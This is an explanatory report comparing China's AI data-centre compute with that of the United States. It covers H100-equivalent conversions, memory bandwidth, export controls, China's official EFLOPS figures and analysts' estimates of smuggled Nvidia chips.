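# China's AI data-centre compute compared with that of the United States, and whether it is enough for frontier training and military use

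## The question and what a reader needs to know to follow it

In the AI industry, "compute" means the capacity of the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models. The United States has the most compute, and China comes second. People in Washington disagree about how large the gap is and whether it matters. Since 2022, US policy has aimed to stop China from getting the most powerful chips.

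The best-known proponent of the view that China has enough compute is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether it would be dangerous for China to have the chips to train a model like Claude Mythos Preview. The American developer Anthropic was holding that model back from general release because of its skill at finding security holes in software. Huang answered that Mythos had needed only a "fairly mundane" amount of capacity, that China had this in abundance, and that it had already passed any threshold worth worrying about. In July 2025 he had told CNN that China already had "plenty of computing capacity" and did not need Nvidia's chips to build its military, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese military use is the largest concern that Washington has given for its restrictions, according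 to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's Huang Says China's Military Unlikely to Use US AI Chips* (2025).

Others think that China has a small fraction of America's compute and that the shortage holds it back. Patel told Huang that some estimates put China's compute at a tenth of America's. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Ostrovsky (2026) in an interview for *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* that limited access to advanced chips is "the primary constraint on China's AI progress". The same article quotes Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the bans on shipments of advanced chips were. Liang's account may be stronger evidence than Egan's because he has had to go without the chips.

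Huang has a stake in the answer. If China has plenty of compute anyway, a ban on sales achieves little and costs Nvidia a market that he valued at $50 billion, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He has also become less definite about smuggling. He used to say he was certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, but in nearly 12 hours before lawmakers on 1 December 2026 he largely answered "I do not recall" or "I don't know", according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). Two days later he told senators that smuggling does happen, in an exchange that Decoding Fox News published in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking* (2026). His claim about compute could still be true, but it needs checking against a count.

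### Three questions in one claim

"China has enough compute" runs together a question about size, a question about training and a question about war.

The question about size is how China's compute compares with the American total. Estimates of that ratio differ partly because they compare different things. Patel's figure of one-tenth combines what Chinese factories can produce with what the country already has. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia, but that compares only the two companies' output. Huang told Patel that the United States has 100 times more compute than anywhere else in the world. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's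 AI compute. Even if Americans owned all the rest, the ratio would be about 19 to one, so Huang's figure cannot be right for China.

China's total compute does not by itself determine whether it can train a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the best available. A training run needs many closely linked chips under one developer's control for weeks or months. A modest number of chips in one place might therefore be enough, even where a larger national total scattered among a dozen rival companies may not be. The standard for a frontier model also rises over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a laboratory with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, and matching it no longer puts a developer near the frontier.

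An armed force may want to run finished models more than train new ones, and its need for secrecy limits whose machines it can use. A country could be well short of the frontier and still have ample compute for many military tasks.

Huang and Patel disagree about what "enough" means. Huang argues that a dangerous model takes a certain amount of compute, that China has that amount, and that further chips change little. Patel replied that there is no key threshold, because any extra compute helps. More compute can train a better model, train the same model sooner, or run more copies. Patel pointed out that a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand, even if every copy is the same model. Huang and Patel could each be right about different uses of compute.

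### What an AI chip does

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with the user's input. Nearly all the computation is multiplying and adding numbers arranged in large grids called matrices. An ordinary processor does a few of these operations at a time, while an AI chip is built to do enormous numbers of them at once. Nvidia came to make AI chips by first making chips for computer games, which need similar arithmetic to draw pictures.

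A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and engineers rate a chip by its FLOP/s, the number of these operations it can do per second. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, can do about 2,000 trillion per second on 8-bit numbers. It has become the common standard for comparing computing power, and one H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the peak arithmetic speed of one H100.

Most chips are not AI chips, which matters for one of Huang's arguments. He told Patel that China makes 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips, perhaps more. *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, a rebuttal in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, replies that such a figure includes the chips that run washing machines and car engines. Making those chips is a real industrial strength, but they can't be used to train a language model.

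### Training, inference and the speed of memory

Developers use AI chips mainly for training and inference. Training makes the model. The chips run a batch of text through it, compare its predictions with the words that followed, calculate which way to adjust each parameter, make the adjustments, and repeat the process with many more batches. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each roughly a short word, and usually has to finish one before starting the next.

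Training a model and running it for users (inference) both take a great deal of compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its capacity about evenly between research and development and inference. In 2024, most of the research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, so the run that produces a well-known model uses a fairly small share of what its developer needs.

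The two kinds of work also strain different parts of a chip. A chip keeps the parameters in memory beside the processor and must fetch them before it can multiply anything. The rate at which it fetches them is the memory bandwidth. AI chips use stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is in short supply worldwide, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

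A rough calculation shows how much memory bandwidth matters. Nvidia's H200 has the arithmetic speed of an H100 and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. If it runs a model with 100 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, producing one token for one user requires about two operations per parameter, or 200 billion. At 2,000 trillion operations per second, that takes a tenth of a millisecond. But the chip must also read all 100 gigabytes of parameters from memory, which takes about 21 milliseconds, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

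Operators partly get around this by serving many users together, so that one reading of the parameters produces a token for each of them. Training processes huge batches of text at once, so its speed depends mostly on arithmetic, while the speed of inference often depends on memory bandwidth. According to ChinaTalk, Huawei's Ascend 910C has a bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and over 22 for Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin. Reading the same 100 gigabytes once would take 31 milliseconds on the Huawei chip, 12.5 on a Blackwell and less than 5 on a Vera Rubin.

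A count in H100 equivalents (H100e) leaves out differences such as memory bandwidth. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with American rules, has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of an H200 but high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attempts a national count in which H20s add little to the total relative to their number, but it describes the chip as arguably better than an H100 at inference.

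### Joining chips into a cluster

A single chip would take too long to train a frontier model, so developers use fast links to join thousands of chips, sometimes hundreds of thousands, into a cluster that can work on one job. China's clusters are smaller than the biggest American ones. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, among the largest in the country, has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

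Huang told Patel that China could make up for its weaker chips by using four or ten times as many, because AI is "a parallel computing problem" and China has energy to spare. The argument has considerable merit. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the text, so more chips can process more text.

At the end of each training step, the chips must combine their results so that every copy of the model receives the same adjustments, and they cannot begin the next step until they have. If the model is too big for one chip, they must also exchange intermediate results during the step. All this data travels over the interconnect, the links between chips, which are much slower than the chips' own memory. According to ChinaTalk, a group of eight Blackwell chips has a total memory bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second, compared with 14.4 terabytes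 per second over the links. The links between groups are slower still.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training step takes 8 seconds of arithmetic and 2 seconds of exchanging data between chips. Using four times as many chips cuts the arithmetic to 2 seconds, but if the exchange still takes 2 seconds, the step takes 4 seconds instead of 10, making it 2.5 times as fast. With ten times as many chips, the step takes 2.8 seconds, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Engineers recover some of the lost speed, but not all of it, by overlapping the exchange with the arithmetic or by giving each chip more text per step.

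ChinaTalk compares two imaginary countries that each have 2 million H100e. The first has about 1.55 million chips, with the best tightly linked in a few purpose-built data centres. The second has about 7 million, mostly weak, and its few good ones are scattered. ChinaTalk concludes that the first can train the next generation of models and the second cannot. The example shows that equal totals can hide unequal abilities, but its result depends heavily on the assumption that the second country's good chips are scattered. Huang replied to Patel that "Huawei is a networking company" and can link its chips well. ChinaTalk objects, correctly, that no link will ever match the speed of a chip's own memory. But this does not quite settle the matter, because links need only be fast enough that the chips seldom wait for data. How much time Huawei's clusters lose to waiting has to be measured.

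### What the export controls restrict

In October 2022 the US government began to require licences to export chips to China above certain levels of arithmetic speed and link speed. It also restricted advanced chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links but about the same arithmetic speed, and in October 2023 the government tightened the rules to cover those chips too. Since January 2026 the government has considered exports of Nvidia's H200 chip case by case, although Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped shipping them.

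The controls are meant to limit China's access to the computing power behind advanced AI and supercomputing, above all for military use. Supporters also want to preserve America's lead in the technology more generally. Huang counters that a ban pushes China to build up its own chip industry.

### Two meanings of "China's compute"

The controls were written mainly to cover shipments, but a Chinese company can use a chip without importing it, for example by renting one in Malaysia and sending it work over the internet. At the Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, complained of reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

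Compute in China differs from compute available to Chinese organisations. The first means all AI chips located in mainland China, including smuggled ones, whoever made or owns them. The second adds the chips that Chinese firms own or rent in data centres abroad. In April 2026, ChinaTalk counted about 1.8 million H100e in the first total and about 2.8 million in the second. The difference of about a million H100e is more than half of the smaller figure. Epoch AI's 5% figure covers less than either total because it leaves out smuggled and rented chips.

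| What the figure covers | Source | H100e | Share of about 20 million sold worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled chips | Epoch AI | about 1 million | just over 5% |
| Compute in China | ChinaTalk | about 1.8 million | about 9% |
| Compute available to Chinese organisations | ChinaTalk | about 2.8 million | about 14% |

The choice of definition can decide a policy question. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, proposed capping China's total compute at 10% of American capacity. His later bill dropped the idea. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies alone own over 70% of the world's AI compute, so the cap would have been between 1.4 and 1.9 million H100e. China's total was well under that cap on the narrowest definition and far over it on the widest.

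OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, roughly as many as ChinaTalk finds in all of mainland China.

These estimates are loose. ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for its wider total and is confident only in the order of magnitude, mainly because smugglers hide their trade and cloud companies do not disclose their customers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a separate estimate of smuggled compute, 660,000 H100e or roughly a third of China's total, which would put that total near 2 million. The two sources agree, but they are not fully independent, since ChinaTalk took many of its figures for legal sales and for Huawei from Epoch AI. A range of 2 to 3 million for early 2026 is a fair starting point.

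The world total of 20 million H100e counts chips sold, and Epoch AI guesses that only about 16 million of those were running at the end of 2025. The total is also going out of date quickly, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, as Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

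## Choosing a unit and reading China's official figures

Chinese officials announce the country's AI compute in EFLOPS, builders describe data centres in megawatts, companies report spending in yuan or dollars, and prosecutors in smuggling cases count chips. An analyst has to convert these figures to one unit before adding them up, and every unit omits some information.

### What each unit hides

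Chip counts are often the easiest figures to find, but they can be very misleading. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s and about 116,000 of its earlier H800s. There are 13 times as many H20s, but their combined arithmetic speed is less than twice that of the H800s.

Outsiders can estimate megawatts from satellite images or grid permits, but the figure does not show which chips use the power. An AI data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so it matters whether a figure covers the chips or the whole site. The state-owned operator China Mobile has contracts for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centres, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), but some of that capacity may not be running yet.

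Spending appears in company accounts, but a dollar buys more compute each year. Epoch AI found that the computing performance per dollar of the chips sold rose about 2.5-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025. Budgets also cover more than chips. China plans to invest 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) in "information infrastructure" by 2030, but that total does not show how much will go to AI chips.

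The table uses Epoch AI's figures for each chip's power draw and price to show arithmetic speed per megawatt and per million dollars.

| Chip | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt of chips | H100e per $1 million of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 1,430 | 40 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 1,100 | 39 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.35 | 880 | 24 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 370 | 12 |

EFLOPS and H100e both measure arithmetic speed, which makes them the best units for adding up different kinds of chips. Both leave out memory, links between chips, software and how much of the time the chips are working. An EFLOPS figure also means little unless the precision of the arithmetic is stated. H100e mostly avoids this problem because it is a ratio between two chips at the same precision.

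### How to compute an H100e

A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits, or binary digits, and that number of bits is the precision. Using fewer bits makes the numbers coarser and the arithmetic faster. An H100 can do about 67 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Engineers call these formats FP64, FP16 and FP8. (INT8 is an 8-bit format for whole numbers.)

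These are "dense" speeds. Nvidia also advertises "sparse" speeds, which are twice as high because the chip skips zeros that occur in a fixed pattern. Most models don't have zeros in the right places, so analysts use the dense figures.

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both compute H100e at 8 bits. For China's H20s, the calculation goes like this:

1. Look up the chip's peak dense 8-bit speed, which is 296 trillion operations per second.
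2. Divide by the H100's 1,979 trillion, which gives 0.15 H100e per chip.
3. Multiply by the 1,495,352 chips in ChinaTalk's count, which gives about 224,000 H100e.

Epoch AI chose 8 bits because AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers for inference, and the major laboratories use them for training too. The choice usually makes little difference to comparisons between chips, because most chips double their speed when the number of bits halves. At 16 bits the H20 does 148 trillion operations per second and the H100 does 989 trillion, so the ratio is again 0.15.

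Some old and new chips are exceptions. AMD's MI250X, of which China bought roughly 3,000, is no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so it scores 0.19 H100e at 8 bits and 0.39 at 16. Nvidia's B200 scores about 2.5 at 8 bits but would score about 5 at 4 bits, because it has a 4-bit mode that is twice as fast as its 8-bit mode and the H100 has no 4-bit mode. IFP, a Washington think tank, also finds that Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, is substantially more powerful at 4 bits than the H100's generation.

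Even H100e figures from the same organisation may not be comparable from year to year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) calculated H100e at 16-bit precision, but Epoch AI now uses 8-bit precision.

### Why the H20 is worth more than its score

The H20 has faster memory than the H100, at 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35. How much that makes up for its slow arithmetic depends on how many users the chip serves at once.

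An H20 can read all the parameters of a 30-billion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, in 7.5 milliseconds, and an H100 takes about 9. With ten users, each reading produces ten tokens, one for each user, and the arithmetic takes less time than the reading. The H20 therefore produces about 1,330 tokens per second and the H100 about 1,120. With 300 users, arithmetic becomes the limit, and the H20 produces about 4,900 tokens per second while the H100 produces 33,000. The two chips are equally fast at around 45 users. A chip must also read each user's stored conversation, so when conversations are long, the H20 compares better with the H100 than this calculation suggests.

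China's 1.5 million H20s have about as much memory bandwidth as 1.8 million H100s, which is eight times their total in H100e. Counting in H100e is reasonable for training, but it can greatly understate how many users those chips can serve.

The same problem affects newer Chinese chips. Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT use the same processor and so would get the same H100e score, but Epoch AI lists their memory bandwidths as 1.6 and 4 terabytes per second. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The index may eventually be a better unit for inference, but most published counts of China's chips are still in H100e.

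### The official figures

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and its National Data Administration both publish figures for the country's "intelligent computing power". In August 2025 a vice-minister, Xiong Jijun, said it had reached 788 EFLOPS at the end of June, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). Five days later the head of the data administration gave a figure of 780 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025).

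The figure of 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 comes from the data administration's annual report on digital China, summarised in Gao's *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026). The ministry then announced 1,882 EFLOPS for the end of March 2026, as reported in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) gives 2,185 EFLOPS for the end of June.

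The latest figure is 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. Zhou and Zhao (2026) report in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* that a ministry official, Xie Cun, announced it on 20 October. The ministry was still using it on 24 November, according to Yicai's *工信部：截至9月底，我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS，同比增长146%* (2026).

The official figures all appear to use 16-bit precision. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, labels the 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 as FP16, and Gao does the same for the 1,590. The ministry's growth rates link the later figures to the earlier ones. The ministry reported growth of 177% in the year to June 2026, and dividing the 2,185 EFLOPS for that month by 2.77 gives 789, almost exactly the 16-bit figure for June 2025.

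"Intelligent" computing power means AI computing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry, treats general computing and supercomputing as separate categories in its *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026). Some announcements give only the larger total for all kinds of computing. Jiangsu province had 88.29 EFLOPS in total at the end of 2025, of which 65.51 was intelligent, according to the provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). Using the total would overstate the province's AI compute by 35%.

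### Converting EFLOPS to H100e

An H100 does about 0.99 PFLOP/s of dense 16-bit arithmetic, so one EFLOPS (1,000 PFLOP/s) at 16 bits is roughly 1,000 H100e. The end-2025 figure of 1,590 EFLOPS therefore converts to about 1.6 million H100e.

| End of | EFLOPS | Who announced it | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | Ministry | 0.8 |
| September 2025 | about 1,050 (worked back from the 2026 growth rate) | Ministry | 1.1 |
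| December 2025 | 1,590 | Data administration | 1.6 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | Ministry | 1.9 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | Ministry | 2.2 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | Ministry | 2.6 |

The March figure is close to ChinaTalk's April count of about 1.8 million H100e in mainland China. This agreement is encouraging because ChinaTalk counted chips instead of starting from the official total. But the two figures may not cover the same chips, so the agreement could be partly coincidence.

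Several things could make the converted figure too high. Officials do not publish a breakdown by chip, and the total may include old or weak cards that analysts leave out. Some data centres may have reported sparse or 8-bit speeds, either of which would double their contribution. The figure also includes installed capacity that nobody uses. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) says that use varies widely between AI data centres, and that those built by local governments and state-owned companies in particular need to deliver more value.

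Other factors could make the official total too low. Owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to declare them, and the armed forces may not report theirs. The total presumably also excludes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The official growth rates are less reliable than the latest totals. Between September and December 2025, the figure rose by half, or about 540 EFLOPS. That is about 540,000 H100e, whereas ChinaTalk estimates that China has acquired about 700,000 Ascend 910B and 910C chips in total since early 2024. Operators may have switched on a backlog of chips bought earlier. The September and December figures also come from different agencies, whose totals no longer match. The director of the National Institute of Data Development put the June 2026 total at 2,400 EFLOPS, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), 10% more than the ministry's figure.

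A wider count probably also explains some of the jump. In September 2026 the ministry announced that it had achieved coordinated nationwide monitoring of computing power, China Daily reported, and with better monitoring the count includes existing machines that were missed before. If so, the figure for June 2025 was too low, and China's compute has grown more slowly than the official 146% or 177% a year.

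Private forecasts fell well short of the official series. IDC, an American market research company, projected 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 and 2,782 for 2028, according to Tao. The official figure for 2025 was 53% higher than IDC's, and by September 2026 the official total was within 7% of IDC's forecast for 2028. Demand did grow quickly. A newer report by IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur attributes a surge in computing to AI agents, which use far more tokens, according to China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026). But if officials also widened their count, IDC's forecast was closer than it looks. The ministry's target is 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, or about 9.9 million H100e if that figure is also measured at 16-bit precision.

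### Comparing official EFLOPS with the Top500 list

The Top500 is a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. To enter, an owner runs a standard program that solves a very large set of equations with 64-bit numbers. In June 2025 the fastest machine, El Capitan in California, scored 1.74 EFLOPS. China's official figure for the same month was 788 EFLOPS, but this does not mean that China had 450 times the compute of America's fastest supercomputer.

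Counting the machine's chips gives a fairer comparison. El Capitan contains 44,544 of AMD's MI300A chips, and Epoch AI rates each at about 0.99 H100e. That makes about 44,000 H100e, or 44 EFLOPS at 16 bits. China's total therefore equalled about 18 El Capitans.

Adding up all the machines on the list would not fix the comparison, because owners choose whether to enter and many of the largest AI clusters belong to companies that don't. Even *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which catalogues AI machines specifically, estimates that its dataset captures only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. A country's share of such a list may depend more on how openly its owners report than on how much compute it has.

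### Mixing precisions

At a Shanghai trade fair in July 2026, Huawei showed a system of 1,024 Ascend 950 cards that does 1 EFLOPS at 8 bits or 2 EFLOPS at 4 bits (Yang, 2026, *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*). Dividing the 8-bit speed by an H100's 8-bit speed of 1.98 PFLOP/s gives about 500 H100e. Dividing the 4-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed would give about 2,000, four times too many.

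The opposite mistake is just as easy to make with the national total. Dividing the 1,590 EFLOPS by the H100's 8-bit speed gives 0.8 million H100e, half the correct figure. The H100's advertised sparse 16-bit speed is the same number, so using it also halves the result.

Dividing the EFLOPS by the number of chips is a quick way to catch the error. The 2 EFLOPS in Huawei's announcement comes to nearly 2 PFLOP/s per card, about twice the 16-bit speed of an H100. Huawei's chips are much slower than that at 16 bits, so the figure must be for a lower precision. If only the totals are available, a gap of almost exactly two or four times between estimates of the same machines usually comes from precision or sparsity.

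## Counting the AI chips inside China

The official total depends on what data-centre owners report. In April 2026, ChinaTalk instead estimated how many chips China had acquired up to roughly the end of 2025, counting legal imports, smuggled chips and Chinese-made chips separately.

| Channel | Chips | H100e | 90% range in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 1.97 million | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
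| Smuggled chips | 0.38 million | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 2.45 million | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Total | 4.8 million | 1.82 million | about 1.4 to 2.7 million (worked out below) |

By this count China has 4.8 million AI chips, but the average one has 38% of the arithmetic speed of an H100. Smugglers brought in about a fifth as many chips as legal importers did, but those chips had nearly the same total speed. Smugglers had a strong incentive to carry the best chips, while most of the chips that China could buy legally were weak.

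### Legal imports and the rules behind them

Legal imports are the easiest to count because the sellers are public companies that publish their revenue. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, so an analyst can estimate imports by dividing Nvidia's H20 revenue by the chip's price. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). At about $12,500 each, that is 1.44 million chips, within 4% of ChinaTalk's figure. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data, so the match checks the arithmetic but is not independent evidence.

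Nvidia sold the older A100 worldwide, so analysts have to estimate China's share of the sales. That estimate is the main source of uncertainty in the total number of chips sold legally to China.

| Chip | When China could buy it | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
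| Nvidia H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X | until October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
| AMD MI308X | from 2024 | 32,500 | 22,000 |

The US Commerce Department imposed licence requirements covering the A100 and H100 on 7 October 2022 (Burgiss, 2025, *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips*). Nvidia then made versions with slower links for China, the A800 and H800.

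On 17 October 2023 the US Commerce Department announced the rules that ended sales of the A800 and H800, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with them. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well. It relented in July, but by then China had its own objections and restricted H20 imports.

The H20 also shows why analysts should count sales rather than production. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge related to excess H20 stock after the April rule, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. A count based on production would wrongly include those unsold chips in the total for Chinese data centres.

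ChinaTalk's figure for the MI308X, 0.66 H100e per chip, looks wrong. It is more than four times the figure for the H20, although AMD designed the MI308X for the same market under the same rule. Correcting it would lower the national total by about 1% at most.

### Chinese-made chips

ChinaTalk estimates that China has acquired 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of its 910Cs. Together they provide about 700,000 H100-equivalents of compute, more than three-quarters of the total from Chinese-made chips.

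Nine smaller suppliers account for the remaining 204,000 H100e. The largest is Alibaba's chip company T-Head, with 470,000 chips, but each is worth only 0.15 H100e. Baidu's Kunlunxin has sold about 200,000 chips and Cambricon 170,000, but Cambricon contributes more compute (44,000 H100e against 26,000) because its chips are faster.

These figures are more reliable than any estimate of smuggling because they come largely from company reports. However, the totals for Iluvatar, Moore Threads and Enflame stop around June 2025, and ChinaTalk leaves out several small companies that publish no specifications.

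The larger doubt is whether Chinese-made chips are as fast as their makers claim. ChinaTalk considers this an open question for Huawei, and it is one reason the low estimate for Chinese-made chips is 560,000 H100e. If Huawei's chips were a third slower than their specifications, China's total would fall by about 230,000 H100e, more than the combined compute of all the A100s, A800s and H800s it imported legally.

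"Chinese-made" is also a loose term. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US government reimposed restrictions meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. Where a chip was made doesn't affect a count of the chips in China, but it matters a great deal for a forecast of Chinese production.

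### How analysts estimate smuggling

Smugglers don't publish sales figures, so analysts estimate the number of smuggled chips with a Monte Carlo simulation. For each unknown quantity, such as the number of dealers, the analyst chooses a range and decides which values in it are likelier. A computer draws a value for every unknown, combines them into a total, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle total, and the middle 90% of totals give the estimate's range. The results can be no more reliable than the ranges the analyst chose.

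For 2024, ChinaTalk used an earlier estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips by Grunewald and Fist at the Center for a New American Security. For 2025, it ran its own simulation 200,000 times and got a median of 312,000 H100e. The previous median of 240,000 rose by 30% because of a single court case, in which US prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of a scheme to divert Nvidia chips worth about $2.5 billion.

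Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, by counting the chips that leave legitimate supply chains and by counting the chips that dealers sell. The two counts should be about the same, because every smuggled chip leaves a legitimate supply chain and reaches someone in China, usually through a dealer.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The alleged diversions add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 H100e and the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed for 111,000, which leaves only about 30,000 for all the others. A simplified version of the calculation goes like this:

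1. Discount each case for doubt about whether the chips reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers did, so take three-quarters, or 106,000 H100e. The evidence on Megaspeed is weaker, so take half, or 56,000. With the other cases, this makes 192,000.
2. Multiply by 0.8, because some of the allegations will be false or exaggerated. This leaves about 153,000.
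3. Divide by 0.25, on the assumption that investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling. The result is about 610,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000. The result depends most on the last step, which assumes how much smuggling investigators detect. If they detect 80%, the estimate is about 190,000, and if they detect 10%, it is 1.5 million. Those two figures are close to the ends of Epoch AI's 90% range, 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate is also the weakest input, since Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

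For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. Sales per dealer are much less certain, and Epoch AI's range is about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, with a typical value near 1,560. At that value, 75 dealers would sell 117,000 chips a year. If 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers, the total is about 143,000 smuggled chips a year, close to the figure Grunewald and Fist reached for 2024 by a similar method.

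Over both years, the dealer method gives a median of 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI combined the results of the two methods into its headline figure of 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, which is narrower than the range from either method alone. Combining two estimates reduces uncertainty if their errors are independent, but these two rely on some of the same cases and press reports, so Epoch AI's range is probably too narrow.

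### Why Epoch AI's figure is higher than ChinaTalk's

Epoch AI's median is 46% higher than ChinaTalk's, and nearly all of the difference comes from 2025.

| Smuggled in 2025 | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 1.44 |
| Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 | 1.71 |

If Epoch AI had used ChinaTalk's mix of chips, its 280,000 chips would equal about 404,000 H100e. So a little over half of the gap of 168,000 comes from counting more chips, and the rest from assuming better ones. Epoch AI thinks that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and the evidence favours this view. The Financial Times found that the B200, a Blackwell chip worth 2.5 H100e, was the most sought-after and most widely available model on the Chinese black market. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case also described shipments of B200s.

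The figures for 2024 are further apart than they look, because ChinaTalk counted all 140,000 chips as H100 equivalents (H100e). Grunewald and Fist had assumed that about a third were A100s, each of which counts as less than a third of an H100. Epoch AI converts their estimate to 103,000 H100e, which lowers ChinaTalk's total for smuggling to about 415,000 H100e.

Using Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e instead of ChinaTalk's 452,000 raises the total for mainland China from 1.82 million to 2.03 million H100e. Each estimate is well inside the other's range, so the evidence isn't enough to tell which is right, but Epoch AI's mix of chips seems better supported.

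### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000 chips

Investigators can also look for smuggling by comparing how many chips a company imported with how many inspectors can find. The most important case is Megaspeed, which has data centres in Malaysia. From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia's inspectors catalogued about 86,000. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the missing 50,000 were B200s, which would give the missing chips the combined computing power of about 110,000 H100s.

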